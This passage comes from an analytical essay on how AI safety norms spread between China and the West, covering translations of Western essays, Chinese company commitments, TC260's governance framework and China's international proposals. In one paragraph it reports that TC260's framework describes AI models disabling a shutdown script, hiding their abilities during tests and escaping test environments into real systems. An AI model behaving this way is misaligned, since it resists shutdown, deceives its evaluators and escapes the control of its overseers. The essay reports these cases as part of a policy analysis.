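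Chinese editors and translators softened or cut the passages that treated China as an enemy. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, shortened the timeline in *AI 2027* and left out everything about China.

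The essays are freely accessible in mainland China and some sources discussed the references to China openly, so AI Frontiers thinks individual writers and editors made the cuts, probably out of self-censorship. They may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. In Acharya's terms, they pruned the essays. Without being asked by any promoter, they also did the relabelling that Western promoters of a norm might otherwise have considered doing themselves.

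Sixty percent of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned competition between the US and China, compared with 18 percent of those on *The Adolescence of Technology*. *AI 2027* is a story about a race between the two countries, so it is hard to summarise without naming them. Amodei's warnings about the Chinese Communist Party in *The Adolescence of Technology* are part of a longer list of risks, so an editor can delete them and still have a coherent essay.

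The cuts removed part of Amodei's argument as well as the branding. He argued that a particular government might use AI to make its rule permanent. A translation that warns only about "large state entities" keeps the general risk but doesn't identify the government, so it would be of little use to anyone trying to restrain that government.

The study counts what Chinese sources published, so it can't show that the cuts gained the essays more readers. That would require comparing the audiences of cut and uncut versions, and AI Frontiers does not report such a comparison. Neutral coverage is also weak evidence of approval, since a writer may avoid taking a position on a sensitive essay out of caution. Reading an essay is a weaker sign of uptake than endorsing it in words. State-affiliated organisations gave the essays little attention. The state media outlet *The Paper* covered two of them,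 and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

The Chinese government was much less receptive in September 2026, when Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rebuked him on 14 September. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". An analyst in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) thought Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and so would not accept a pause shaped by American companies.

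Amodei wrote both the January essay and the public proposal, but editors could cut whatever offended them from the essay, while the ministry had to answer the proposal as he had made it. The proposal also asked China to slow down. That idea met resistance outside China too, where President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China alone.

### How foreign ideas reach Chinese regulators

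Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI rules at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, says that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates, work out what is useful in them and feed it into the regulatory process. Foreign promoters of a norm need not take part, and may not know that this is happening.

The origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) fit this account. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history through dozens of interviews. A small group of Chinese scientists began raising AI safety concerns in the late 2010s. These concerns gained standing in China in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI and attended the Bletchley summit. After Britain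 and the United States set up safety institutes, well-connected Chinese experts created an equivalent that suited China's politics and launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025.

These experts are the kind of local advocates that Acharya thought localization needs, since they are hard to dismiss as agents of foreigners. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues still suspect that the government backed the association mostly to gain a part in international discussions.

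Official Chinese texts also present foreign ideas without naming their source. A box in TC260's 2026 framework describes AI systems acting in unexpected ways, including models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities once they noticed a test, or escaped a test environment and broke into real systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of the last kind, but the committee attributes all the examples to unnamed industry reports. The warning is as strong as most Western ones, so the drafters evidently didn't have to weaken it to leave out its origin.

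Chinese experts may instead have reached similar conclusions because they were watching the same technology. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says AI safety rose on the government's agenda largely because of technical progress, and also because groups inside China raised the issue. On this view, the government accepts that it must think about AI safety but has not yet settled on a position.

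### The company commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed commitments on AI *anquan*. Zhipu AI had already signed the Seoul summit's commitments that May. In July 2025, CnAISDA's members launched an expanded text in Shanghai. According to ITHome, the additions covered international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced AI, so the original was further from the Seoul text than the comparison below suggests. The Seoul column follows the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

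| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, July 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for managing risk | Name a leader and set up specialist teams |
| Severe risks | Set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable | Set "realistic" risk baselines, and assess misuse in high-risk settings |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
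| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with a focus on reliability in fields such as medicine and finance |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety practices and each model's limits, with no deadline |
| Protecting systems | Guard unreleased models against theft | Encrypt business data, detect poisoned training data and test infrastructure for weaknesses |
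| Other countries | Share information | Share best practice and help narrow the gap in AI skills |

The Chinese drafters kept the risk-management procedures, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They dropped the promise to stop and replaced "thresholds" with a looser word. They also added detail on data and infrastructure, where the security sense of *anquan* is clearest, and asked companies to take precautions when releasing open-source models.

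Dropping the promise to stop weakened the norm on paper, but the difference in practice may be small, since the Chinese signatories at Seoul had still not published their frameworks by November 2025.

CAICT, which leads the Chinese initiative, planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. It already runs a safety benchmark that covers "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", topics that a Western researcher worried about loss of control might also choose. But Ding found that the benchmark's May 2025 results covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to present false statements as fact. The first half of CAICT's later research report also cited only hallucination results, with rates above 10 percent for all fifteen models tested. Outsiders therefore know that CAICT has designed tests for power-seeking, but not how any company performed on them.

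### The national risk framework

TC260 has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote the third edition with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The third edition came out on 14 September 2026, the day Guo rebuked Amodei. TC260 releases the framework during an annual cybersecurity week, so the date was not a reply to him.

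The three editions paid growing attention to the risks that Western AI safety researchers emphasise. The first covered flaws in AI systems and their misuse. The second added effects on society, such as lost jobs, and a method for grading risks. As *The Conscience Fallacy* notes, the second edition also warned that future systems might "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". The third focuses on agents. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might outrun human control, and its principles call for internationally agreed rules on catastrophic risks.

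The comparison below sets it beside the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| | TC260's third edition | OpenAI's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A standards committee guided by the internet regulator | The company it governs | European lawmakers |
| Binding? | No, though regulators may use it as a benchmark | A company policy, though California requires large developers to publish such policies and follow them | Yes |
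| How it grades risk | By a system's use, intelligence and scale | By tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control | Extra duties for models that pose systemic risk |
| Who checks | Companies, third parties and regulators | Mostly the company, with advice from outside experts | The European Commission |

Like China, the American company OpenAI has borrowed vocabulary. Its document uses the headings "systemic risk", a term from European law, and "critical safety incident", a term from Californian law. OpenAI adopted the European term because the law behind it carries fines.

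TC260 kept two risks that are now widely accepted, loss of control and models deceiving their testers. It made promoting innovation the "first task" of AI governance and listed political concerns beside technical ones. For example, it lists the risk that attackers could make a model produce "illegal information", a category that in China includes much political speech. It also criticises closed models, which most leading American developers sell, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards. It is equally direct about the risk that users can remove the safeguards from open models, in which many Chinese developers specialise.

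In one clause of its framework, TC260 blames unnamed countries for using export controls to block the supply of chips and software. American officials would see that this means the United States and could hardly endorse the text. TC260 included the clause even though Chinese editors had cut such accusations from American essays about China.

Checking compliance is the least developed part of the framework. An official at a state research institute told China National Radio (CNR), in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that the framework combines companies' self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, of the internet regulator's technical centre, told CNR that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. China Daily's *Safety framework covering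 AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes a law professor who calls the framework a benchmark rather than a mandatory rule.

### A counterpart to the safety institutes

CnAISDA puts development first in its Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and safety first in its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The founders introduced the English name in Paris in the same month that Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

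The association shares the early institutes' interest in catastrophic risks but does not itself perform their main function, testing models. Singer and colleagues conclude that it exists chiefly to represent China abroad and advise the government at home, and that its official status is deliberately ambiguous. It is a network of existing organisations centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the government does not have to choose a single institution to lead on AI safety. France and Canada have also built their institutes as networks.

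The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, all members of CnAISDA, run their own tests. They check for risks ranging from help with making dangerous chemicals to answers that harm China's image. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA can therefore discuss shared tests with a foreign government but probably cannot commit a Chinese developer to taking them.

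### Convergence or the same words

Sheehan and Scott Singer, who also works at Carnegie, think Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are moving closer together. Singer called the December 2024 commitments evidence of "a surprising consensus" among developers in the two countries. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China cares about the same risks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, points to Chinese rules that require testing before release. Concordia AI wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

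China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks the resemblance is misleading. It points to national standards from March 2025 that require developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December commitments contributed to the standards.

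The group also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gave stock answers about the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's suggested some programmes but added official language about national unity.

These tests show censorship, but one political question cannot show whether a company also checks its models for dangerous help with pathogens. A firm can help write a standard on banned speech and still be sincere about a separate pledge on something else. The group's argument about enforcement is stronger. Developers cannot legally launch a public chatbot until they file it with the regulator and meet its standards, whereas the commitments and TC260's framework are voluntary. The state checks political content first and leaves most of the work on catastrophic risks to companies.

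Zhang (2025) argues in *Different fields, different appropriateness?* that Chinese ideas of proper AI governance differ between security, technology and diplomacy because different people dominate each field. This helps explain why both those who see convergence and those who doubt it find evidence for their view. The first group mostly cites scientists and diplomats, while the second cites the officials who control information.

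Evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese AI safety norms are partly converging with foreign ones. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a regulator's warning about loss of control and biological risks, the staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and limits on the help another model, Kimi, gives with cyberattacks. Experts in DigiChina's *Forum* say Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference was the first time he is known to have mentioned losing control of AI, but they doubt that he meant what foreign researchers mean by it.

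Priorities also differ. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape control but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The strongest evidence for convergence would be a Chinese regulator blocking a model's launch because the model had failed a test for dangerous abilities rather than one for banned speech.

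### How other countries receive China's proposals

China also promotes its own norms abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The table follows Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026).

| Chinese initiative | Host | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution on AI and development, 2024 | UN General Assembly | Adopted by consensus |
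| Group of Friends on AI capacity-building | Works alongside the UN, with Zambia as co-chair | Eighty countries and UN bodies |
| Action Plan, 2025 | China, though it calls the UN the "main channel" | No explicit endorsement from developing countries by May 2026 |
| World AI cooperation organisation | A new body that China proposed | No backing from developing countries by May 2026 |

Chinese proposals have done better under the UN's name than under China's, which fits the claim that neutral hosting widens uptake. But the UN initiatives offered training and cooperation and asked for almost nothing in return. Governments also had little to endorse in the new organisation. Its timetable, leadership and structure were still unclear when Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260's 2026 framework already calls the organisation an authoritative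 platform.

Basu thinks developing countries are hesitant because they want to avoid ideological quarrels and keep working with China, Europe and the United States at once. They attend China's seminars and buy its products without adopting its view that the state should control technology. Dislike of China is probably not the main reason for the hesitation, since Pew's survey found trust in Chinese regulation of AI in several developing countries.

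Earlier Chinese diplomacy on internet governance followed a similar course. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, found that China preferred to work through existing forums and offer incentives, and that it had modest ambition and ability to change the global system. Controls on online content have since spread to many countries, but Basu attributes this mainly to those countries' domestic politics, so counting every new censorship law as a success for Chinese norms would overestimate China's influence.

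China has also shared authorship to a limited extent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the World Internet Conference, lists contributors from Brazil, Britain, Germany, Russia and Sri Lanka, but everyone in its writing group belongs to an institution based in China. For foreign readers, the writing group is a better guide than the list of contributors to how far the text is a joint one.

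Chinese practices may spread further through software than through declarations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI. China Media Project asked DeepSeek's model about Uyghurs through an outside service and still got the stock answer, so the restriction was in the model and not only on DeepSeek's website. If a ministry in another country builds a public chatbot on such a model, it could apply a Chinese speech norm that it never endorsed, much as companies apply European rules outside Europe. Its engineers could retrain the model to remove the restriction if they noticed it.

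The American government is the hardest to persuade. Basu finds that the US AI Action Plan treats diplomacy mainly as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, so moving a Chinese proposal to the UN would not make it more acceptable in Washington. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes each government as seeing the other as the obstacle to AI safety. Lim writes that Beijing wants an equal role in setting the standards, and renaming an American text would not give it one.
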